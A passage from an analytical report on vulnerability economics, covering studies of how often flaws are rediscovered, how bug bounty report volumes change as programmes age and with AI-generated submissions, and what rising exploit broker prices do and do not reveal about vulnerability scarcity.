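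Rescorla also considers a pool of flaws that slowly runs out, so that attackers eventually find every one. Keeping quiet about a flaw still delays the damage, and people usually prefer harm to come later. If harm counts for 3 per cent less with each year of delay, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12 per cent more harmful than discovery by a defender. At 12 per cent a year, it must be about 52 per cent more harmful. He thinks even a 12 per cent difference in harm is unlikely.

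The balance changes if attackers are already using the flaw or if the maker can fix it without revealing it.

Rescorla's argument is weakest in assuming that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. In the example with 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, the two searchers together find about 84 of the 1,100, so Rescorla's limit would put the chance of rediscovery at no more than 8 per cent. But the second searcher finds 16 of the first one's 50 flaws, or 32 per cent, because a flaw that somebody has already found is probably an easy one.

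Rescorla saw part of this problem. He acknowledged that if people found flaws in a fixed order, the next researcher would soon find any flaw that the first kept secret. He also accepted that people sometimes rediscover obvious flaws, but thought the chance would be small or zero for most flaws. That may be true, but people only decide whether to report flaws that have been found, and those are the most likely to be found again.

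### Credits in Microsoft's bulletins

Ozment gave several reasons why researchers might find the same flaws. They use similar tools, the part of a product that matters for security may be small, and one discovery often prompts a search for similar flaws, as it did in OpenBSD.

Ozment examined the security bulletins that Microsoft published from 2002 to 2004 to see how often different people found the same vulnerability. The bulletins covered 288 vulnerabilities and named at least one outside finder for 182 of them. When a bulletin named more than one finder for a flaw, he checked public reports or wrote to the finders to find out whether they had worked independently. He confirmed 14 cases of independent discovery, or 7.7 per cent of the 182. Two of these had three independent finders.

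Microsoft may not have credited every later finder, and it could credit only people who reported a flaw before the patch. Ozment says patches usually took less than three months, but for the 14 rediscovered flaws, the median time from the earliest known report to the patch was about 110 days, and three of them took more than a year. This suggests that people would have rediscovered more flaws if patches had taken longer.

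Ozment thought this disproved the claim that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, though in his later dissertation he more cautiously called it "strong anecdotal evidence" that independent rediscovery occurs. The evidence shows that the chance of rediscovery is not close to zero. But at 7.7 per cent, reporting would be worthwhile under Rescorla's condition only if secret attacks did 12 times as much damage as public ones. To refute Rescorla's conclusion, Ozment would have needed to know the chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life, which must be higher than the chance before a patch.

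### Duplicates in public bug trackers

Herr and colleagues used software projects' records of reported bugs. They counted only vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, except in the encryption library OpenSSL, where they also counted medium-severity ones.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
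| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the paper's October 2017 revision. The original version, released that July, relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels. Many of those labels marked repeat reports from one person or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. Checking the labels by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The revision also dropped an estimate from the original abstract that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

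In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscoveries came more than six months later, although by then Google had probably patched most of the flaws.

If all flaws were equally easy to find, and people had equally long to find each one, about 6 per cent of the rediscovered Chrome flaws should have had more than one duplicate. About 20 per cent did. The expected shares for Firefox and Android were 7 and 12 per cent, but the actual share was about 30 per cent for both. One flaw had 11 duplicates. Some of the excess must come from flaws that took longer to patch, but the gap is large enough to cast serious doubt on Rescorla's assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find.

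Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) used much larger samples in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. They collected 25,358 reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022, at all levels of severity. They separated flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, from those only in development releases, which mostly testers use.

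| Release | Outside reporters | Average time to patch | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 days | 8.6% |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 days | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 days | 9.3% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 days | 12.4% |

Flaws in Chromium's stable releases had twice the rediscovery rate of flaws in its development releases, but they stayed unpatched more than six times as long, and more than six times as many outsiders reported them. When Atefi and colleagues compared only flaws that were still unpatched in a given week, the rediscovery rates were lower for stable releases. They conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, probably because people find and fix many of the easy ones during development.

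Atefi and colleagues also found that the chance of rediscovery fell quickly in the first few days after a report and then levelled off at a low value. If all flaws were equally easy to find and people kept searching at the same pace, the daily chance of rediscovering an unpatched flaw would stay constant. They infer that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. The early peak could also come from many people examining new code at the same time. Atefi and colleagues considered whether people were holding flaws back until the code reached a stable release, but found no higher rewards for doing so.

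### A private stockpile

Bug trackers contain only what people choose to report. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses rare data from a private group that kept its finds secret. The data cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities other people had found and made public.

The overlap Ablon and Bogart found depended heavily on the length of the period they examined. The median was 0.87 per cent when they divided the record into 90-day periods and 5.76 per cent with one-year periods. Over the whole 14 years, the overlap was 40 per cent. The one-year figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

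The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, possibly because the sellers searched where others were also looking.

Ablon and Bogart tested whether the type of vulnerability, the platform or access to the source code predicted how long an exploit would last. They found no significant differences, but acknowledged that they may have had too little data to detect any, so their results do not show that all flaws are equally easy to find.

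These rates matter to governments that keep vulnerabilities for spying or law enforcement. US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw or report it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to report one. The 90-day figure supports keeping a flaw for a short operation, but it is little help in judging the risk of keeping it for a decade.

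### Why the rates differ

The different time periods explain only part of the gap. Herr and colleagues found that people had rediscovered 6.9 per cent of Chrome's severe flaws within a month of the first report, about eight times RAND's figure for 90 days. Over comparable periods, flaws in the public trackers were much more likely to be rediscovered than those in the private stockpile.

Differences between the searchers probably explain much of this gap. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different methods from people who publish their finds. Fuzzing, for example, often finds different flaws from those that people find by studying the code. Herr and colleagues count cases in which ClusterFuzz and an outsider found the same flaw, and the outsider may have used a similar fuzzer, which would make such overlap more likely.

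The 3.5 per cent rate for OpenSSL is probably too low, partly because the project's records miss at least one rediscovery. A Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in April 2014, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so Heartbleed is not one of the two rediscoveries in the table. Someone connected with the project also told Herr and colleagues that open-source developers may patch a flaw within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

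Different counting rules can produce different rates even for the same product. Herr and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 4.6 per cent for Chrome, less than half their own. Atefi and colleagues' data had 18 duplicates for every 100 original Chromium reports. That is much higher than either of their rediscovery rates, partly because one flaw can have several duplicates.

How severity affects rediscovery is less clear. Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues figures that show a rediscovery rate of 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next level down. But Atefi and colleagues found that, in both browsers, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others. They suggest that higher rewards lead more people to look for severe flaws, which could hide any tendency for such flaws to be harder to find.

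Rescorla's argument depends on how often attackers find flaws that defenders already know about, which none of these studies measures directly. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had used. These differed from the flaws that outsiders reported, both in severity and in the releases they affected. The RAND figures leave out cases in which another secret group held the same flaw.

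Herr and colleagues discuss five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Somebody else had already found one of them in use, and it had been patched. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, but they warn against relying on it because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

### What the overlap implies about the pool

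Ablon and Bogart point out that a small overlap could mean either that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. The simple model shows why the rate alone cannot settle this. If searchers find each flaw at a yearly rate b, the chance that someone finds a known flaw again within w years is

1 − e^(−bw)

This formula does not include the size of the pool. To estimate that size, we also need to know how many flaws people find in a year, which is about b times the size of the pool.

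Data on Chromium's stable releases allow a rough estimate of the pool's size. A rediscovery rate of 8.6 per cent over an average of 81 days gives a b of about 0.41 per year. Atefi and colleagues count 8,152 reports for these releases over 14 years, or about 580 a year. Dividing 580 by 0.41 gives a typical pool of about 1,400 vulnerabilities. This count of reports includes duplicates but omits reports that do not say which release they affect.

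The value of b is plausible because it implies that a flaw lasts about 2.4 years on average, close to the 2.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for Chromium from the age of its code. The two estimates use different evidence, but both depend on flaws that people found.

The figure of 1,400 is therefore better read as the number of flaws that were fairly easy to find with the methods of the time. The many repeated duplicates suggest that some flaws were much easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Google's own staff and tools also reported different kinds of flaws from outsiders, which pushes the estimate too high. We can't correct for either error without data on how large these differences were for each flaw.

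Changes in the rediscovery rate are also hard to interpret. The ratio of duplicates to original reports in Chromium was fairly stable from year to year. Under the simple model, this would suggest that b had changed little, but the pool could still have grown or shrunk. Herr and colleagues reported in their original abstract that the rate rose across their whole data set, reaching 19.6 per cent in 2016. However, their Android records cover only 2015 and 2016, and Android had by far the highest rate, so adding it would have raised the overall rate even if no product's own rate had changed.

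### When searchers use similar AI models

These records all end by 2022, before AI models became common tools for finding vulnerabilities. If many people now use the same few models, they may find the same flaws more often than earlier searchers did.

Two of the AI searches already described suggest that separate searches can find the same vulnerability. Anthropic's researchers assigned a different file to each run to avoid duplicates, and all eight models in AISLE's tests detected the same FreeBSD flaw, though the testers may have shown them where to look. Neither example measures how often people working independently find the same vulnerability.

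Overlap may also depend on how people use a model. The Arizona State University team roughly doubled the total number of Linux flaws it found by changing how its models worked through the code. Two teams that use the same model with different procedures might therefore find far fewer of the same flaws than two teams that simply ask it to find a vulnerability.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and a popular model has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of 100 of them but only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding each of the rest. Two teams that use the model separately would each find about 55 flaws, with 25 in common. From these figures, the capture-recapture method would estimate a total of about 120 flaws. Fixing all 85 that the teams found would still leave about 90 per cent of the program's flaws, though its maker might take the many duplicates as a sign that the search was nearly finished.

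Those fixes could still be very useful. An attacker with the same model would have about a 46 per cent chance of finding a flaw that one of the teams had found. Under Rescorla's condition, reporting such a flaw would be worthwhile if secret attacks did at least 1.2 times as much damage as public ones. If all 1,000 flaws were equally easy to find and each team still found 55, secret attacks would have to do at least 17 times as much damage. The case for fixing the flaws a team finds is therefore stronger when attackers use similar tools, even if the fixes hardly shrink the pool.

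To learn more about the other 900 flaws, the maker would have to compare the model's findings with those of people or tools that search differently. The overlap would probably be smaller and the estimate higher, but the estimate would still miss flaws that are hard for all of them to find.

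## What bug bounty programmes yield as they age

When two people report the same flaw to a bug bounty programme, usually only the first is paid. Someone who searches for a week without finding a flaw is not paid either. Bounty hunters therefore have to consider how long a flaw will take to find as well as the reward for it.

A programme typically publishes a table of rewards, which depend on the type of flaw and the importance of the product. When a hunter sends in a report, staff check whether the flaw is real and new, and how serious it is. Some software makers run their own programmes. Others use a platform such as HackerOne, which handles reports and payments for many organisations. Anyone can report to a public programme, while private programmes accept reports only from invited hunters.

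If a programme's supply of vulnerabilities is shrinking, it should receive fewer reports as it ages. But reports would also fall if hunters left for newer programmes, or if the rewards no longer justified the effort of searching.

### A hunter's choice

Suppose a programme covers software with 1,000 vulnerabilities. Twenty hunters each search for 50 hours a month and find one vulnerability every 25 hours on average, so together they report 40 a month. New code adds 40 vulnerabilities a month, which keeps the total at 1,000. The average reward is $1,000, so each hunter earns about $2,000 a month.

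Another company then opens a programme that pays only $600 on average. Few people have searched its software, so finding a flaw takes just ten hours. A hunter who moves there would find five flaws a month. Even if someone else had already reported one, the other four would earn $2,400.

If 15 of the 20 hunters move, reports to the old programme drop from 40 to 10 a month, although its software has as many vulnerabilities as before. The table compares this with a case where all the hunters stay but fewer vulnerabilities remain.

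| | Vulnerabilities | Hours searched a month | Reports a month | Hours per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 15 hunters leave | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 25 |
| Pool shrinks | 250 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

The maker receives ten reports a month in both cases. It could tell the two cases apart only if it knew how long the hunters had worked.

Once the other hunters have left, the pool starts to grow, because new code still adds 40 vulnerabilities a month. After a year it would contain about 1,340, a third more than before, and the five remaining hunters would be sending in about 13 reports a month, two thirds fewer than before.

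The maker could probably win hunters back by raising its average reward above $1,200. But if the pool had really shrunk to 250, an hour of searching would earn only $10, so many hunters would leave and reports would fall faster than the pool.

### Early results from browsers and websites

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the Chrome and Firefox programmes over three years. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, an average of roughly $1,160, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190, an average of roughly $3,000. Mozilla's rewards were fixed, while Google's were usually low but could be high. In both programmes, most people who earned a reward earned only one.

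We can't tell from these totals whether flaws were becoming harder to find. Bounty counts leave out most of the vulnerabilities that were patched. Bounty hunters contributed only 28 per cent of those in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Outsiders' share of all valid reports may be larger. It was 48 per cent for Chromium and 30 per cent for Firefox in the longer records that Atefi and colleagues collected, though these figures include duplicates.

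*An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) examined website flaws reported on HackerOne, where 99 organisations had public programmes, and on Wooyun, a Chinese platform where people could report flaws in almost any organisation's site. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, reports to many of the HackerOne programmes were declining, which suggested that the organisations' security was improving.

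The researchers also found that hunters were much more productive when organisations paid them. This makes the decline harder to interpret, because hunters who respond to money may leave a programme when they can earn more elsewhere. Zhao and Grossklags later studied that possibility with two other researchers.

### How reports fall after a launch

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed rewards from 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of launch, followed by a long decline. Across all 35, the number of bugs found each week fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch.

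Under this formula, the rate falls by 24 per cent each time a programme's age doubles. After a year, a programme receives about a fifth as many reports a week as it did in its first week. Over the second year, the rate falls by another 24 per cent. Individual programmes varied widely. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, while reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after its programme launched.

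A steep early fall could mean that hunters quickly found the easy flaws and left the hard ones, or that interest faded after the launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the shape of the decline may partly reflect how people schedule their work and attract one another to a programme. Even if depletion caused the whole decline, the formula has no point at which the flaws run out, because total finds keep growing by about half whenever the programme's age doubles.

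Maillart and colleagues also looked at individual hunters. Within one programme, the frequency with which hunters reached their kth find fell as k^(−1.85), while their total reward by that point rose as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives a measure of expected payoff:

k^(−1.85) × k^1.40 = k^(−0.45)

Within one programme, this measure falls by a hunter's tenth find to about a third of its value for the first. Across all programmes together, it rises slightly with the hunter's number of finds, k, as k^0.19. Hunters therefore do better if they spread their work over several programmes.

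Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in skill and outlook. Hunters soon run out of the flaws they are good at finding, but a newcomer who thinks differently can find others. They report that one hunter's finds in one programme reach an upper limit of about 40, although the caption to their graph gives 400. Their calculation leaves out the cost of searching and can't distinguish hunters who could find nothing more from those who chose to stop.

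New hunters seem to keep up the supply of finds. Programmes with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. If earlier finds had used up much of the pool of flaws, each extra hunter should have added less. But this compares different programmes, and those with the most flaws to find probably attract the most hunters, so reports to each programme could still be falling over time.

To test whether new programmes draw hunters away from existing ones, Maillart and colleagues estimated how monthly reports varied with the number of launches. They used 1,212 monthly counts. That is too many for 35 programmes to have produced between HackerOne's start in December 2013 and February 2016, so this analysis must use a larger sample or a longer period. In their simpler models, each launch was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. In the model that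 compares each programme with itself over time, the effect was weaker for older programmes and disappeared at about 16 months of age.

### Programme age on HackerOne

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, including those of private programmes. The data cover August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports. The paper estimates how the number of valid reports a programme received each month depended on its age, its rewards, how quickly it dealt with reports, the number of new programmes and the type of company.

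Sridhar and Ng found that a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, other things being equal. This is a large difference, since the median programme received four. They attribute it to bugs becoming harder to find.

The estimated decline depends heavily on what is compared. The figure of 2.56 comes from comparing each programme with itself at different ages, where reports fell by 0.128 for each month of age. When Sridhar and Ng also compared programmes with one another, the fall was only about 0.02 a month and not statistically significant. They point out that organisations that joined HackerOne early may differ from those that joined later, which is a good reason to prefer the first comparison.

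But the first comparison can't separate a programme's age from gradual changes across the whole platform, because programmes get older as those changes happen. Sridhar and Ng accounted for the programmes that opened in a given month, but not for how many were already competing for hunters, so a steady increase in rivals could look like an effect of age.

Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones launched, but Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. Sridhar and Ng argue that the earlier result may be biased because organisations might join when existing programmes are receiving many reports. But that would make launches coincide with more reports, so it can't explain the drop. Their own estimate is also imprecise. If ten programmes opened in one month, the effect could be anything from a loss of 4.6 reports per existing programme to a gain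 of 1.7.

They also estimated that doubling the rewards would bring in only about 7 to 15 per cent more reports. They warn that ageing programmes that do not raise their bounties will receive significantly fewer reports, but their figures imply that a programme would have to multiply its rewards more than fortyfold to recover 2.56 reports a month. They acknowledge that they probably underestimated the effect of money because they could not measure how serious the flaws were. They also could not measure how much software each programme covered. When an organisation adds software to its programme, hunters have new flaws to find, which could hide a decline in reports about the old software.

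### A pay rise at Google

Google provided a more direct test of the effect of rewards in July 2024, when it raised them in the programme that covers many of its own websites and services. The rewards had hardly changed since 2013. The highest rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while those for the least important products stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Google, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. It covers 957 vulnerabilities from 487 hunters, leaving out finds from special events and grants.

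| | Finds a month before | Finds a month after | Rise in finds per 1% rise in average reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | about 37 | about 50 | 0.2% |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.2% |
| Flaws in the most sensitive products | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.2% |

The 7.2 in the last row is based on only about six finds before the change and 20 after it, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 2.2 or as high as 32.

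The number of new hunters did not rise much, but a few of them were unusually productive. Hunters who had taken part before the change also found more flaws in the most sensitive products. These people already knew the programme, and Google's products are unlikely to have suddenly contained ten times as many such flaws. The count before July 2024 was therefore probably low largely because hunters had put in too little effort, not because there were few flaws to find.

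Google complicated the comparison in October 2024 by launching a separate programme for its cloud services, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Wang and colleagues combined the two programmes in their main analysis. When they left out cloud flaws, the number of flaws found in the most sensitive products still rose, but the total did not. A large grant in December 2024 may have drawn some of the best bug hunters away from the ordinary programme.

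The weak response to higher rewards for ordinary flaws could be a sign of depletion. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters may already be finding almost as many of the easy flaws as they can. They also suggest another explanation, that many people report flaws they come across in other work and higher rewards would hardly change how many of them do so. They couldn't test either idea because they had no data on how many vulnerabilities Google's products contained at any time.

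There is fairly good evidence that reports to many programmes decline with age. But Maillart and colleagues, Sridhar and Ng, and Wang and colleagues all lacked data on the hours that hunters worked, so they could not separate depletion from changes in hunters' behaviour. A maker could run a better test by paying comparable teams by the hour to search the same version of a program once a year, and fixing what they found in between. If the teams used the same methods and their finds per hour fell, the number of vulnerabilities that those methods could find would be shrinking.

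### AI-generated reports and new rules

Since 2025, AI has made the number of reports even harder to interpret. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a surge in poor reports, many of them AI-generated. The platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334 per cent in three weeks. Most of the extra reports are no guide to how many flaws remain, but staff still have to check them. If 40 of a programme's 100 reports are valid, its staff check 2.5 reports for each valid one. Adding 400 invalid AI-generated reports would raise that to 12.5.

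Platforms and software makers responded with stricter rules, which Oyama and colleagues list:

- In May 2026, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of each reported flaw.
- Immunefi limited new hunters to one report a day until they had earned a reward.
- Cantina introduced deposits, which it keeps if a report is spam or low-effort AI output.
- In March 2026, Bugcrowd announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk.
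- The Node.js programme stopped accepting reports from newcomers with no track record.

Google also changed the formatting criteria for its Chrome programme in March 2026.

Such rules can also reduce valid reports. In Oyama and colleagues' model, skilled hunters join a programme only if they expect to earn enough to cover the cost of taking part. When a platform raises that cost, some leave. Those who stay search harder because they have fewer rivals, but total searching still falls, and so do reports, even if the software has not changed. Attackers don't use the platform, so the rules don't raise their costs, and they face less competition for the same flaws. The software's maker saves money on checking reports but runs a higher risk of a break-in.

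Valid AI-assisted reports could have the opposite effect. Suppose the pool in the earlier example had shrunk from 1,000 to 250, but AI made each hour of searching five times as productive. If all 20 hunters stayed, they would send in 50 reports a month, more than the 40 they sent in when the pool held 1,000. If they all used similar tools, more of those reports might be duplicates, which would lower the hunters' pay. Oyama and colleagues cite evidence that duplicates rose disproportionately when many new hunters joined during the COVID-19 pandemic.

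It is still unclear how much AI has changed the yield of valid reports. Wang and colleagues studied how rewards affected human effort in 2024, before the AI tools they mention came out. Oyama and colleagues model the number of hunters but don't measure what AI-assisted hunters find.

The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Its maintainer had acknowledged months earlier that even a lower reward would put off some professional researchers. But people kept finding vulnerabilities in curl after the bounty ended. When Anthropic's model scanned the code later that year, outsiders were still sending the project many good reports of flaws they had found with AI.

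## What exploit prices say about scarcity

Exploit brokers buy software flaws for their customers to use in attacks, unlike bug bounties, which pay for flaws that the software maker will fix. If vulnerabilities are becoming scarcer, brokers' prices should rise, and the prices they advertise have risen more than tenfold since 2015. Errata Security read high prices for iPhone exploits as a sign of scarcity, but prices can rise for several other reasons.

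### Buyers and sellers

Brokers buy zero-day exploits from researchers and resell them, usually to government agencies and their contractors. Many agencies want to break into phones but can't practically build the tools themselves, as Lawfare points out. Zerodium, which opened in 2015 and closed in 2025, was the first broker to publish a full price list. Its rivals included Crowdfense in Dubai and Operation Zero in Russia.

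According to The Register (2019), Zerodium based its payments on how popular and secure the target was and on the quality of the exploit, including its reliability and which versions of the target it worked on. Brokers offer the most for zero-click exploits, which work without any action by the victim, while one-click exploits need the victim to do something, such as open a link. They also offer more for persistence, which keeps the attacker in control after the phone restarts.

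Software makers buy complete attacks too, so they can fix the flaws. Apple offered at most $200,000 in 2016, according to The Hacker News (2016). By October 2025 it was offering $2 million for a zero-click exploit, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that Google's reward programmes paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 per cent more than the year before.

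### Why one attack needs several flaws

From November 2025, attackers used a kit called DarkSword against iPhones. It exploited six vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026). When a victim opened an infected web page in Safari, the kit ran its code inside the browser's sandbox. It then escaped the sandbox, took over a process that plays media, and used that process to attack the phone's kernel. It could reach the passwords and files the attackers wanted only after this last step. One of the six flaws let the kit bypass pointer authentication, which detects tampering with the addresses a program uses.

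An attacker has to get past every one of these barriers to complete the attack, so the price of a chain depends on the number of barriers as well as the number of flaws at each.

Suppose a phone has a single barrier with 100 flaws, and finding one of them costs $100,000. If all flaws are equally easy to find, halving the number that attackers can use doubles the cost of finding one. The table compares this phone with three others.

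| | Flaws at each barrier | Flaws attackers can use at each | Cost of finding one | Cost of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Four barriers | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Four barriers, with a protection that makes three quarters of flaws useless | 100 | 25 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| One barrier, after depletion | 6 | 6 | about $1.7 million | about $1.7 million |

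The chain costs 16 times as much in the third row as in the first, although nobody has removed any flaws. An attack on the depleted phone costs about the same, so no one could tell from the price alone whether the phone contained 400 flaws or six.

### Advertised prices since 2012

The next table shows the prices buyers advertised for remote attacks on iPhones, Android phones and the Chrome browser. Single figures are maximums, and a dash means there is no comparable price. Most of the figures also appear in other publications, but the Chrome prices for 2012 and for Crowdfense in 2019 come only from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). Those two prices are less certain because AI agents compiled that list from news reports, leaks and court records.

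| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Press estimates | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | – | – |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | – | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | – |
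| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million | $3 million |

Between Zerodium's first list and the Crowdfense list that 9to5Mac reported in 2024, the maximum price for an iPhone exploit rose by about 37 per cent a year, and the maximum for a Chrome exploit rose by about 54 per cent a year. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* cites a 2022 study which found that brokers' maximum prices generally rose by about 44 per cent a year.

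Part of this increase comes from comparing one broker's prices with another's. In 2019 Crowdfense offered 50 per cent more than Zerodium for an iPhone attack, although both were buying flaws in the same software. The most Crowdfense offered for an iPhone attack rose from $3 million to $7 million in five years, or about 18 per cent a year, and its top offer for a Chrome attack rose by about 15 per cent a year.

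Zerodium also changed what it was buying. SensorsTechForum reports that its maximum price for Android rose from $200,000 to $2.5 million in 2019, but the higher price was for a new category, a zero-click attack with persistence. To earn Zerodium's 2015 price for Chrome, an exploit had to run code and escape the sandbox. By January 2019 it also had to gain higher privileges on the device, according to SecurityWeek.

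The table leaves out Operation Zero's 2023 offer of $200,000 to $20 million for a phone attack. With a range that wide, the maximum is a poor guide to a typical payment. CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* put the usual price at $1 million to $3 million for a particularly good phone exploit and in the low hundreds of thousands for one that merely worked.

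### From high prices to few flaws

To infer from these prices that few vulnerabilities remain, we would have to assume four things:

- Brokers pay roughly what they advertise.
- What they pay depends mainly on what exploits cost to build.
- Exploits cost more to build mainly because usable flaws are harder to find.
- Usable flaws are harder to find because fewer flaws remain.

There is little evidence that brokers pay what they advertise, and the researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that it is hard to know what they do pay. He pointed to leaked records from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. They show that it paid researchers in instalments and could cancel the remaining payments if somebody discovered the exploit in use elsewhere. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that brokers usually pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum.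 If Crowdfense paid 70 per cent in 2019 and 30 per cent in 2024, it would have paid $2.1 million for an iPhone attack in both years, even though its advertised maximum more than doubled.

The same compilation lists actual sales. Hacking Team bought three exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in, from one researcher between 2013 and 2015, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. These sales are the closest thing to a series of real prices for similar exploits, and the price fell slightly. More recently, Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. That is less than a hundredth of the $20 million the broker advertised, though the two prices aren't fairly comparable because the exploits were stolen and may not all have been complete chains.

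Some of the largest reported prices cover more than exploits. Dark Reading's *Receipt for €8M iOS Zero-Day Sale Pops Up on Dark Web* (2022) describes a document from the spyware company Intellexa that lists a price of about €8 million for attacks on iPhones and Android phones, 100 infections, data analysis and a year's warranty.

The assumption that prices follow building costs is also weak, because buyers value the same exploit differently. In 2007, according to the compilation of prices, one US agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

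Several other things affect what buyers will pay:

- **Exclusivity.** In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit, or $60,000 for exclusive rights to it. Without exclusivity an exploit can spread widely. The Hacker News' *DarkSword iOS Exploit Kit Uses 6 Flaws, 3 Zero-Days* (2026) describes a second-hand market that gives groups with limited resources access to top-quality exploits.
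- **Politics and purchasing rules.** 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* attributes higher prices for WhatsApp exploits partly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that US agencies demand such high levels of accuracy, trust and stealth that they buy too many expensive exploits.
- **Legal risk.** Williams received a prison sentence of 87 months, and the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026. Sellers may want more money if they face such risks.
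- **Expected life.** If an agency values access to a phone at $1 million a year, it will pay up to $3 million for a chain that lasts three years but only $1 million for one that lasts a year.

Exploits that are expected to stop working sooner can sell for less, even if flaws are becoming scarcer. RAND found that one private group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but ForkLog reports that faster updates by Apple and Google have since shortened exploits' lives. Exploits that chain several flaws together are especially fragile because fixing any one of the flaws can break the chain. If each flaw lasts five years on average, a chain of four will last about 15 months. Faster fixing could therefore make a chain less valuable to a buyer while making flaws scarcer, although agencies that need constant access would have to buy chains more often.

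Exploit chains probably cost more to build than they used to. Security Affairs reports that when Zerodium raised its Android price in 2019, it said full chains had become "very hard and time consuming" to develop and credited the security teams at Google and Samsung. Those teams could have made chains harder to build by removing flaws or by adding barriers and protections, as in the numerical example, and we can't separate these two effects using the price.

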